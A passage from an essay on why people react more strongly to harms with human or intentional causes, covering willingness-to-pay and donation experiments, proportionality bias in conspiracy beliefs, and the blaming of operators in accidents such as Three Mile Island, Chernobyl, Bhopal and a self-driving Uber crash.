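Covid-19 is the clearest evidence that a threat can cause alarm without an enemy. Within about four months of the first reports from Wuhan, governments had closed schools, borders and workplaces across much of the world. Seasonal influenza has never had that effect. Neither virus has intentions, so the difference is better explained by Covid-19 being deadlier and arriving suddenly.

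Road deaths support the same conclusion. About 1.2 million people die on the roads each year, far more than terrorists kill, and the danger is present on every journey. These deaths are unintended, but the toll also doesn't change suddenly, staying much the same from year to year. Either fact could explain why road deaths cause so little alarm.

Ozone depletion resembles climate change more closely. Both are side effects of useful products, and much of the harm comes later. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most uses of them in sprays four years later. The discovery of the hole over Antarctica in 1985 then gave the public a sudden and alarming picture of the damage. But the response also depended on cost. A few companies made the gases and could develop substitutes, whereas replacing fossil fuels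 means changing most of the world economy. The strength of a government's response may therefore not match how much a threat alarms people.

### The same damage from different causes

Experiments avoid these difficulties by describing the same damage to everyone and varying only its cause. Several use a method from environmental economics in which people say how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as the survival of a species. Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993), in *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, asked about 16 threats to health and the environment, attributing them either to people or to nature. Respondents offered significantly more when people were the cause, though the effect was not large. The gap was wider in one comparison from this line of research, which is probably an extreme case. People offered about $19 to save Mediterranean dolphins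 from pollution, but only about $6 to save them from a new virus.

These answers may not measure how much anyone values the dolphins. In a companion study, Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, presented each problem as a headline followed by one sentence about a remedy. Visitors to a San Francisco science museum either named a sum they would pay or gave a rating, and the 37 issues ranked in nearly the same order whichever question was asked. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, concluded that people use dollars to express how strongly they feel. They compare this with research on lawsuits against companies, in which people rated a company's behaviour as equally outrageous whether it had done mild or severe harm. If payments mainly express outrage, a systemic harm could grow very large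 without attracting much money, because nobody has behaved outrageously. In the same research, however, people set higher punitive damages when the harm was severe.

The size of a harm often has surprisingly little effect on how much people will pay to prevent it. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, cites a large survey in which people offered only 57% more to preserve 57 wilderness areas than to preserve one. He considers giving more weight to harms that people cause another bias, because these questions are meant to value an outcome, and the outcome is the same whatever caused it. Respondents might disagree about that purpose, since paying to stop a polluter may also deter other polluters, which isn't true of stopping a virus.

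The effect also appears when people aren't asked for money. Across four experiments, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, found that people judged the same outcome, such as a given number of dead birds, to be worse when humans had caused it. People also judged nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about their risks. Both technologies are human-made, so a preference for nature can't explain that difference. Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute it to people's existing feelings about a hazard, which influence how they interpret new facts. Similarly, people may find the phrase "oil spill" unpleasant whether or not they are looking for a culprit.

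### Who threatens the seals

A Dutch study of what people would pay to protect seals in the Wadden Sea comes closest to comparing a systemic harm with one that has a culprit. The economists Erwin Bulte and Aart de Zeeuw, who ran it with two American colleagues, described it in *Hoeveel is de zeehond ons waard?* ("How much is the seal worth to us?", 2002). They used a panel of more than 2,000 households that represented the Dutch population. They told each respondent that the seals were threatened by a virus, by rising seas due to climate change, or by drilling for oil and gas. Each person then accepted or rejected a single price for protecting the seals, between 10 and 120 guilders. Because different people saw different prices, the economists could estimate the average amount that people would pay under each threat.

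People would pay 34 guilders more (about €15) if the threat was climate change rather than the virus, and 68 guilders more (about €31) if it was drilling. Bulte and de Zeeuw had arranged the three causes by increasing injustice. Nobody is responsible for a virus, almost everyone is responsible for climate change, and a small group drills for profit. The full report, *The Effect Of Varying The Causes Of Environmental Problems* (Bulte, Gerking and colleagues, 2005), calls the extra payment for human causes an "outrage effect". It found no support for the competing idea that people pay out of a sense of moral responsibility for damage they helped to cause. That idea would predict the highest payments for climate change, to which most respondents contributed.

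Climate change attracted 34 guilders more than the virus, which is a problem for Gilbert's argument because everybody causes climate change and nobody intends it, while the virus was natural. Drilling attracted another 34 guilders more than climate change, which suggests that having a small, identifiable group of culprits also makes a difference. But the Dutch had recently argued fiercely about gas drilling in the Wadden Sea, and respondents may also have thought drilling was easier to stop than sea-level rise.

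The amounts people offer also depend on how researchers ask. People who faced a purely hypothetical question offered about 40 guilders more than those the researchers had reminded of their budgets or warned of a possible tax. In *Do Causes Of Environmental Problems Affect Hicksian Equivalent Surplus?*, Bulte, Gerking and colleagues (2004) again used a Dutch sample but asked how much compensation people would demand rather than how much they would pay. They found that only the outcome mattered, not its cause. Because the effect of cause depends on the wording of the question, it is weak evidence for an alarm that evolution built into the brain.

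### Why victims of human-caused disasters receive less

The preference reverses when the money goes to human victims, according to four British studies in *Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011). In the first study, 76 visitors to university open days read that a storm had burst the dams on a tropical island and left its people at risk of famine. In one version, the dams were well built but the storm was exceptionally strong. In the other, the dams were weak because officials had stolen some of the money for building them. Willingness to donate averaged 5.31 out of 7 in the first version and 4.55 in the second, an effect size of about 0.5.

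To explain why the islanders would get less even though they had stolen nothing, Zagefka and colleagues start from the theory that people need to believe the world is just. Innocent suffering threatens that belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the victims must have done something wrong. Victims are harder to blame for an earthquake than for a war or a failure of government, since they might have fought in the war or elected the government. Donors who blame the victims also see them as passive, and then give less.

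The later studies tested this explanation. In one, 115 students read that either drought or armed conflict had caused most of the world's famines, and could then donate some of the £3 they received for taking part. Those who read about conflict blamed the victims more, and this blame, together with the impression that the victims were doing little to help themselves, accounted statistically for the difference in giving. In the last study, 196 students read about villagers whose homes rebels had destroyed. They gave an average of £1.74 if the villagers had stayed out of the conflict and £1.40 if they had supported another militia. Telling students that the villagers were already rebuilding made them say they would give more, but did not significantly change what they gave.

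These results show that blaming victims reduces donations, but other things may reduce them too. For example, a reader who learns that officials stole the money for the dams might reasonably expect them to steal the relief money, and the first study did not measure that suspicion.

Charities see differences in the same direction but cannot isolate the cause. IRIN's *Blame game influences charitable giving* (2011) reports that Save the Children had raised $225,000 of the $40 million it sought for people affected by conflict in Côte d'Ivoire, but raised $25 million after the earthquake and tsunami in Japan. The two countries also differed in news coverage and in their ties to wealthy donors.

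The dolphins and seals may have attracted more money under human threat partly because nobody could blame the animals for the threat. The payments also differed in purpose. Money for the seals would prevent the damage, which means opposing whoever causes it, while money for the islanders would help people who had already suffered. A villain could therefore make people more willing to stop a harm and less willing to help its victims. No study here tests that directly, since the same people were never asked for both kinds of money.

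### Separating intention from human cause

Most of these experiments vary whether people caused the harm, not whether they meant it. The companies that pollute the sea or drill for gas want oil, gas or profit, and they kill animals as a by-product. Respondents may still think the harm was intentional, as most people did with Knobe's chairman. The human causes in Zagefka's studies include deliberate acts such as war and theft, but the officials who stole from the dam fund did not want a flood. The higher payments for dolphins and seals are therefore evidence about the effect of human causes, and only indirectly about Gilbert's claim that people respond to intention.

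A decisive test would describe one danger with a fixed number of expected deaths and give it five possible origins: nature, the ordinary behaviour of millions of people, one careless company, a company that knew and did not care, and a group that wanted the deaths. Researchers would also vary whether the danger arrives this year or in thirty years, and whether it develops overnight or gradually. Each of the 20 resulting versions would go to a different group of readers. If readers worried more about the group that wanted the deaths than about the careless company, whatever the timing, intention itself would be adding to their alarm. If they worried equally about both but less about nature, a human cause would be enough to explain the extra worry.

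Moral offence is harder to separate from intention, because wanting people to die is offensive in itself. But Gilbert joked that millions would protest if eating kittens caused climate change, and in that case the people eating the kittens would cause offence without intending any warming. People can also accept an intended harm. In 2011 American army engineers blew up a levee in Missouri and flooded farmland to protect the town of Cairo, Illinois, which many people thought was justified.

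Researchers would need to measure attention as well as worry, for instance by recording which reports people choose to open and what they remember a week later. They would also need to ask separately for money to prevent the danger and money to help its victims. By varying the number of deaths, they could find how many more deaths from a natural cause it takes to worry readers as much as a deliberate threat does.

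## Large events and conspiracy explanations

Some people explain a systemic harm by supposing that a group secretly arranged it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper called the general form of this idea "the conspiracy theory of society", the view that one explains a social event by finding the people who wanted and planned it. He compared it to Homer's account of the Trojan War, in which quarrels among the gods on Olympus decide what happens on the battlefield. Popper thought that people had stopped believing in the gods but had put powerful groups, such as monopolists or imperialists, in their place.

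Popper objected that hardly anything in social life turns out exactly as someone intended. A man who has to sell his house in a small village wants a high price, but by offering it for sale he pushes local prices down. Someone looking for people who wanted prices to fall might well find some hopeful buyers, though they did nothing to cause the fall. Popper thought the main task of social science was to explain results that nobody wants, such as depressions and most wars. He accepted that people often conspire, but believed they seldom get what they planned.

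One proposed explanation for why people believe conspiracy theories about large events is proportionality bias, the tendency to expect large events to have large causes. If a single gunman seems too small a cause for the death of a president, people may look for a bigger one.

### Assassinations that succeed and fail

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Susan Jacques found in 1979 that people suspect a conspiracy more often when an assassin kills a president than when the attempt fails. Leman and Cinnirella (2007), in *A major event has a major cause*, gave 64 people one of four versions of a report about an attack on an invented president, who either died or survived. Participants then rated the likelihood that eight statements about the attack were true. They were more inclined to endorse a conspiracy when the president died. This was unrelated to how strongly they believed in real-world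 conspiracy theories, so the inference doesn't seem limited to people who habitually believe such theories. The sample was small, however, with an average of 16 people per version.

McCauley and Jacques argued that the inference can be rational, because conspirators may be more likely than a lone attacker to succeed. Suppose that 20% of attacks on presidents are conspiracies, and that conspirators kill their target half the time but lone attackers only 10% of the time. In 100 attacks, conspirators would make 20 attempts and succeed in 10, while lone attackers would make 80 attempts and succeed in 8. The probability that a successful attack was a conspiracy is therefore

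(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 0.56.

Conspirators would also account for 10 of the 82 failures, so a failed attack lowers the probability of a conspiracy from 0.20 to about 0.12. Someone who reasons this way isn't more suspicious overall, since the same rule raises suspicion after a death and lowers it after a failed attack. The numbers are invented, but any others would shift the probability in the same directions as long as conspirators succeed more often.

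### Consequences that came later

To find out whether people go beyond this reasoning, researchers have to vary something that gives no clue to the cause. *Consequence-Cause Matching* (LeBoeuf and Norton, 2010) varied an event's consequences while keeping the event the same. In one story, someone assassinates the president of a small, peaceful country. A British newspaper then criticises the dead leader, which sets off protests and terrorist attacks against Britain. The British prime minister either responds aggressively and starts a world war, or responds peacefully and calms things down. Readers did not suspect a conspiracy equally often in the two versions, even though the prime minister's response has no bearing on who killed the president. Other stories gave similar results.

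| Story | Participants | Cause chosen | After the worse outcome | After the better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assassination, then war or peace | 74 | a conspiracy rather than a lone gunman | 76% | 54% |
| Kennedy's assassination prolongs the Vietnam War or does not affect it | 224 | a conspiracy | 75% | 64% |
| A student's computer crashes, and he loses a job offer or keeps it | 129 | a malicious virus rather than a faulty fan | 73% | 56% |
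| A disease infects every animal in a zoo and kills most or only a few | 130 | a bear rather than a rabbit | 36% | 20% |
| A man is late for work and is fired or promised promotion | 40 | a quarrel with his wife rather than stopping to buy her flowers | 75% | 40% |

McCauley and Jacques's argument doesn't apply to these results, except possibly the Kennedy story. If his death prolonged the war, people who wanted the war would have had a motive to kill him, so the outcome might be evidence about the cause. The story about the small country avoids that problem, but its result comes from only 74 people. With 37 in each group, the gap between 76% and 54% is eight people.

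The five results are also weaker evidence than they might seem, because all of them were close to the borderline. If the outcome made no difference, chance would still produce a gap as large as each of these between 3% and 6% of the time, and psychologists usually accept a result when that figure is below 5%. A strong effect would normally have produced some much clearer results.

*When consequence size predicts belief in conspiracy theories* (Van Prooijen and Van Dijk, 2014) reports five studies that support the effect but show its limits. In two of them, people read that an opposition leader in an African country had either died in a car crash or survived one. Those who read that he died believed more strongly in a conspiracy, but only if they had taken the perspective of the country's citizens. A purely rational account has difficulty explaining this condition, because if sabotage is more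 likely than an accident to kill, a detached reader has as much reason to be suspicious as a citizen does. Another study traced the effect of perspective to a wish to make sense of the event.

LeBoeuf and Norton likewise concluded from later experiments that people match causes to consequences because they need to see the world as predictable. If so, people who feel they lack control might find conspiracy theories more attractive. The six online studies in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* found no sign of this. Participants who recalled feeling out of control endorsed conspiracy theories no more than those who recalled something neutral or nothing at all. This counts against one version of the motive, though people could match large causes to large events for some other reason. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the assassination experiments,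 so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Belief in a conspiracy theory may depend as much on the official explanation for an event as on the event's size. *Conspiracy theories*, a research assistant's summary of work by the psychologist Andy Vonasch, describes two experiments on large fictional events. People were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about these events if the official cause was small, because they didn't believe that cause. The most popular conspiracy theories on Reddit showed the same pattern.

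This could help explain why the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 have produced less disbelief than Kennedy's death. As many as 60% of Americans believe in a Kennedy conspiracy, according to USApp, a blog on American politics. In 2013, 11% thought the government had knowingly allowed the 2001 attacks, and in 2016, 25% thought it had definitely or probably planned them. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people, so if only the size of an event mattered, they would have produced more disbelief. But the official account already attributes them to a conspiracy by 19 hijackers and their organisation, whereas the official account of Kennedy's death blames one gunman. The comparison is rough because the Kennedy question covers any conspirators, while the other two cover only the government.

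### From assassinations to recessions

McCauley and Jacques's calculation starts from the fact that someone attacked the president, so the only open question is whether the attacker had help. Nobody has to attack an economy for a recession to happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that some group tries to cause a recession, that one follows half of these attempts, and that in other years one begins 15% of the time anyway. The probability that somebody was trying, given that a recession has begun, is

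(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.15) ≈ 0.03.

The recession justifies a little more suspicion of a plot, but it is still about 30 times more likely to have been unplanned than planned. A deep recession would justify more suspicion than a shallow one only if plotters tended to cause deeper recessions than ordinary lending and spending do.

Proportionality bias need not lead to a villain either. The participants who chose the bear over the rabbit wanted a bigger cause, and the bear meant no harm. Someone who only wants a cause as large as the 2008 crisis can blame the world's mortgage markets, which are larger than any secret committee. The case of the man who was late for work may better explain why villains appeal, because people there matched a bad outcome to a bad cause. A fee structure that seemed reasonable to everyone who used it is a large cause but not an obviously bad one.

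People do accept systemic explanations of economic trouble. In *The conspiratorial style in lay economic thinking*, Leiser, Duani and Wagner-Egger (2017) asked 289 people in the United States, Israel and Switzerland about 14 topics, including banks, inflation and unemployment. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with four statements. One gave the textbook view that markets work well, another blamed the government for failing to do its job, and a third said that small, powerful groups manipulate the economy. The fourth gave what Leiser and colleagues call the "bad invisible hand" view, that the market system itself can produce results nobody wants.

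In all three countries, participants agreed most with the bad invisible hand and government failure statements, and clearly less with the conspiracy ones. If people strongly preferred explanations with a villain, participants should have agreed more with the conspiracy statements.

However, some statements were more extreme than others. The conspiracy statement about stock markets said that a select few easily manipulate them and cost small investors a lot of money. The "bad invisible hand" statement said that stock markets are an effective way for businesses to develop, but also give wealthy individuals more power. This second statement was easier to agree with, and it still mentioned agents. When 40 other people tried to match the statements to the four views, they chose the intended view only a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

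Participants who blamed conspirators also tended to blame the system, rather than treating the two as competing explanations. Agreement with the conspiracy view correlated with agreement with the bad invisible hand view (0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more strongly with the government failure view (0.70). People who distrusted politicians tended to accept all three. People who believed in astrology, clairvoyance and premonitory dreams tended to agree more with the conspiracy view, but not with the other two.

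Leiser and colleagues also asked what had really happened to the money that "disappeared" in the financial crisis. Respondents who chose the answer that it was now in the hands of certain people tended to agree more with the conspiracy view. Market value can fall without anyone receiving the difference, although the question encourages people to think someone did. For example, if a company has a million shares trading at $100 each and the next buyers will pay only $60, its market value falls by $40 million, but nobody has received that amount. The answer is still partly right, because anyone who sold at $100 has kept the money.

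Participants who said they didn't know where the money had gone tended not to support the conspiracy view. Leiser and colleagues take this as evidence that conspiracy theories satisfy a need to explain distressing events. Alternatively, people who readily admit ignorance may be more careful about every claim, including claims about conspiracies.

### An enemy outside the system

A person can believe both that markets go wrong by themselves and that somebody is steering them. The historian Richard Hofstadter described how the two ideas fit together in "The Paranoid Style in American Politics" (1964), which draws on American political writing from the scares about Freemasons onwards. In this writing, everyone is caught in the mechanism of history except the enemy, who acts freely. He makes history happen or turns it from its normal course. He starts runs on banks, causes depressions and then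 enjoys the misery.

*Conspiratorial Beliefs and Cognitive Styles* quotes Hofstadter's description of the supposed conspiracy as "a gigantic and yet subtle machinery of influence". A believer can therefore describe large institutions and long chains of causes in some detail, as long as someone outside the machinery set it going. *Conspiracy Mentality Predicts Public Opposition to Foreign Trade* describes one such theory about the 2008 financial crisis, whose supporters held that Wall Street bankers caused it deliberately to expand the power of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In this theory the bankers foresee everything, although the managers of Lehman Brothers destroyed their own firm. Popper credited Karl Marx with seeing that capitalists are as trapped by their circumstances as workers are, and complained that many of Marx's followers had replaced this insight with a story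 about wicked capitalists.

Hofstadter called the style paranoid and meant the word as an insult, though he denied that he was diagnosing anyone. The literary theorist Fredric Jameson was more sympathetic. He thought people need a mental map of the economy, like the rough one they have of their city, but cannot form one because the economy is too large and too little of it is visible from any one place. In "Cognitive Mapping" (1988) he called conspiracy "the poor person's cognitive mapping". In his view, the map is wrong, but the people who draw it are right that distant events are connected and affect their lives.

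Jameson later applied the idea to conspiracy films such as Alan J. Pakula's *The Parallax View* (1974), in which a reporter discovers a corporation that recruits assassins. The corporation has offices, application forms and a personality test, so the audience sees something that resembles how large organisations really work. This also solves the problem that H. Porter Abbott identified in stories about emergent behaviour, which is the difficulty of showing how thousands of small decisions add up to one large pattern. The storyteller can instead show a few people in a room deciding on the pattern.

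In *Empire of Conspiracy* (2000), a study of American culture after the Second World War, Timothy Melley connects such stories to "agency panic", his term for an intense fear that outside forces control what one does and thinks. Melley observed that people with this fear often give the system the qualities they fear losing, so that a bureaucracy or the advertising industry seems to have a will of its own, and a conspiracy theory becomes hard to distinguish from personification.

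Jameson and Melley interpret texts, and their claims about what conspiracy stories do for people are difficult to test. In the survey by Leiser and colleagues, people who blamed the market system also tended to suspect manipulators. This offers modest support for the claims, since one would expect it if both beliefs express the same unease, but both could equally come from a general dislike of how the economy works.

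### Conspiracies that are real

Several philosophers think this discussion starts from a prejudice. Charles Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, agrees that Popper refuted the conspiracy theory of society, the view that every social event is the result of a successful plot, but argues that no sane person holds it. Pigden defines a conspiracy as a group's secret plan to influence events partly by covert action, and history contains plenty of these. A coup requires one, and some coups succeed. In 1688 English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, and several of King James II's officers had arranged in advance to desert him.

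Pigden adds that a failed conspiracy can also change history. The Communist officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 wanted to save the Soviet Union but hastened its end. That outcome was unintended, as Popper would expect, but nobody could explain it without mentioning the plot. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, goes further and finds the arguments that conspiracies tend to fail unconvincing. The question is hard to settle partly because undiscovered conspiracies cannot be counted as successes.

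If conspiracies are common enough, each alleged one should be judged on its own evidence. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith defends this position, called particularism, and defines a conspiracy theory as any explanation that gives a conspiracy an important causal role. By that definition, the official account of the 2001 attacks is a conspiracy theory, and a true one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* reports that philosophers have generally been slower than scholars in other fields to dismiss such theories, and have proposed criteria for judging them individually.

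Pigden gives an example of how hard it can be to tell whether an outcome was planned. When George II came to the British throne in 1727, he publicly hesitated over his choice of chief minister. Rival politicians competed for his favour by offering him a larger income from Parliament, and he got more than any king before him. Perhaps Queen Caroline had advised him to delay to get more money, or perhaps he couldn't decide and was lucky. Pigden argues that nothing in Popper makes the second explanation more likely. Only evidence such as letters or overheard conversations could show which is right.

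The king's gain doesn't prove that anybody planned the event. The same is true of recessions, since somebody nearly always profits from one. John Paulson's hedge fund made about $15 billion in 2007 by betting against American mortgages, but the fund didn't make house prices fall.

Popper and Pigden disagree less than they seem to if the starting probability that a conspiracy caused an event depends on the kind of event. That probability is close to 1 for a coup and very low for a recession, though strong enough evidence could outweigh it in either case. Popper's warning is best read as advice about method. Someone who asks only who wanted a recession will not learn how recessions arise, even if a few people did want that one.

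Finance has real conspiracies too. Before and during the 2008 crisis, traders at several banks colluded to manipulate Libor, an interest rate that determined payments on loans and other contracts around the world. Barclays paid American and British authorities about $450 million in 2012 to settle its part in the manipulation. People who had suspected the traders were right about Libor, but Lehman Brothers would have failed even without the manipulation.

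## Blaming operators for accidents in complex systems

After an industrial accident, people usually blame whoever was at the controls for carelessness, whereas conspiracy theories blame plotters. An operator or pilot hardly ever wants the accident and may die in it. Such a person has neither the malice nor the strength that Bergstrand and Jasper expect of a villain, but people can still blame them and look no further for causes.

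### Three Mile Island, step by step

The best-known case is the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Nuclear fuel goes on producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so water has to keep covering it. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reconstructed what happened:

1. Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that helped to carry heat away from the reactor stopped. Pressure in the cooling water rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. Eight seconds into the accident, the reactor shut down automatically.
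2. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the power holding it open had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.
3. Two minutes in, emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute.
4. The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure. It was rising, and their training had taught them never to let the tank fill up. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, they turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.
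5. The water around the fuel began to boil. Steam pushed more water into the pressuriser, so the gauge still suggested that there was plenty.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, the system was losing more than 750 gallons of water a minute. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted. No gauge showed whether water covered the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that nobody had seen a need for such a gauge because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation.

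The President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island found that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but did not think this identified the fundamental causes. "Operator error" doesn't explain why trained people turned off the water that would have saved the plant. They did it because the one gauge they trusted was misleading, more than 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and their instructions were confusing.

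In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency water. Their reactor was running at only 9% of its power, and they found the open valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers, but the company sent no warning. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the sociologist Charles Perrow traces the engineers' memo through the company to a manager who, when stopped at a water cooler, gave an answer that his colleague could not interpret. Since two crews made the same mistake, different operators would probably not have prevented the accident.

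The press quickly blamed the operators. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes a Los Angeles Times headline from two weeks after the accident, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Time published *Human error is to blame* that summer. Elish criticises the President's Commission for contrasting human failures with equipment that mostly worked. This is a little unfair, because the Commission explained on the same page that the human failures included those of managers, suppliers and regulators.

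### Accidents that a system makes normal

Perrow had never thought about industrial accidents before the Commission asked for his help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. He developed his answer into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties.

Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for hospital staff, explains that in a tightly coupled process, each step has to follow within a certain time once the process has started. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a cancelled lecture can wait a week. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so several small failures can combine faster than anyone can work out what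 is happening.

Training can't cover every combination of faults. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that one or two might be in the wrong position at any time. Among 1,000 valves there are 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible sets of three. Nearly all of these are harmless, but nobody can test them all. Perrow called accidents that arise from such combinations "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, however rare they are.

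He also argued that many operator errors count as errors only in retrospect. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's own experts had shared the operators' fear of filling the pressuriser. After the accident the company told plants to keep the emergency pumps on, but this proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, and the instructions moved back toward the old ones. When operators break a rule and it works, nobody investigates, so the record contains only the cases that went badly.

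Companies have a financial interest in blaming operators. In Perrow's view, an owner would prefer an accident to be a freak event for which nobody is liable. The owner's second choice is a single failure that can be corrected, such as a badly trained operator. If the design itself makes accidents inevitable, the plant may have to close. That interest is enough to explain why Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators, without any psychological bias.

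### Two official accounts of Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a test of its electricity supply. That August, Soviet scientists presented their explanation in Vienna. They said the reactor had weaknesses that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned into a disaster, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. An analyst at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already said the accident "certainly was human error", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, found the Soviet account plausible and based its first report, INSAG-1, on it.

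Six years later the group corrected itself in INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Staff switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it and it didn't affect the accident, but leaving it off for about 11 hours showed little concern for safety |
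| Staff blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| An operator's mistake made the power plunge | The cause is unknown |
| Staff left too few control rods in the core | They did, but they didn't know the main reason why this was dangerous |

The most important finding concerns the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. At Chernobyl, each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power in the lower part of the core. INSAG thought this effect was probably decisive.

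Engineers had discovered the fault in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes, but never made them. The Soviet experts did not mention the fault in Vienna, and INSAG wrote that its first report would have been different if they had. The operators also had no convenient way to check how many rods were effectively in the core, because the computer that calculated the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

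INSAG still did not clear the staff. When they could not reach the planned power, they changed the test on the spot and ran it at 200 megawatts, which INSAG considered their most serious fault. But it traced the accident to a poor "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including its designers and regulators. INSAG had coined this term for attitudes and practices that put safety first. In an article published by Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for it, went further and blamed the designers. Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, also attributes the accident to faults in the reactor. Dyatlov and the plant had an obvious interest in this conclusion, as the Soviet authorities had in the earlier one.

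### A saboteur at Bhopal

Union Carbide, an American chemical company, has long maintained that a disgruntled worker deliberately caused the Bhopal disaster. On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from its Indian subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal and killed thousands of people. Water had entered a storage tank and started a violent reaction, and the company says the worker put it there. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant at a firm the company had hired, argued for this explanation in 1988. He cited a missing pressure gauge, where someone could have attached a hose, and log entries that he believed staff had altered. He also argued that the water could not have come from a routine washing of the pipes, which many people believed was the cause.

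Former workers disputed this account, and no court has convicted anyone of sabotage. How the water got in remains contested. Even if the sabotage theory were true, it would not explain the scale of the disaster. The plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool. The flare tower, which should have burned off escaping gas, was out of service, and the scrubber that should have neutralised the gas could not handle so much of it.

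Even in Kalelkar's version, the saboteur acted maliciously but meant only to spoil a batch of chemicals, not to kill anyone. In 2010, an Indian court convicted seven former officials of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

### Why blame stops at the nearest person

The psychologist James Reason described two ways of explaining accidents in "Human error: models and management" (2000). Investigators who take the person approach look for forgetfulness, inattention or recklessness in the people closest to the accident, and respond with retraining, discipline and warning posters. Those who take the system approach assume that people will always make mistakes, and try to find out why the defences against those mistakes failed. Reason compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, some caused by what people do at the time and others by decisions made years earlier,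 and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Reason thought that blaming individuals is more satisfying than blaming institutions, and that it suits managers. The two principles Hart and Honoré found in common sense also point to operators, even those who meant no harm, because operators are often the last people to act voluntarily and have often broken a rule.

Elish adds that automation can make misdirected blame worse. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. After ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose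 until the wings lost lift. The nose got so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. News reports stressed the pilots' confusion.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, and the New York Times put "Computer Mistake" in its headline. Elish points out that these accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, while moral crumple zones tend to form in the first days after a dramatic event.

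On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. Elish contrasts this with the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg correctly and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

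The NTSB's final report, published after Elish's article, only partly fits her argument. It listed Vasquez, the driver, first among the causes because she had been looking at her phone. But it also criticised Uber for weak supervision and inadequate protection against the boredom of the job. The company had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez, the only one to face a criminal charge, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

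### The collision over Washington

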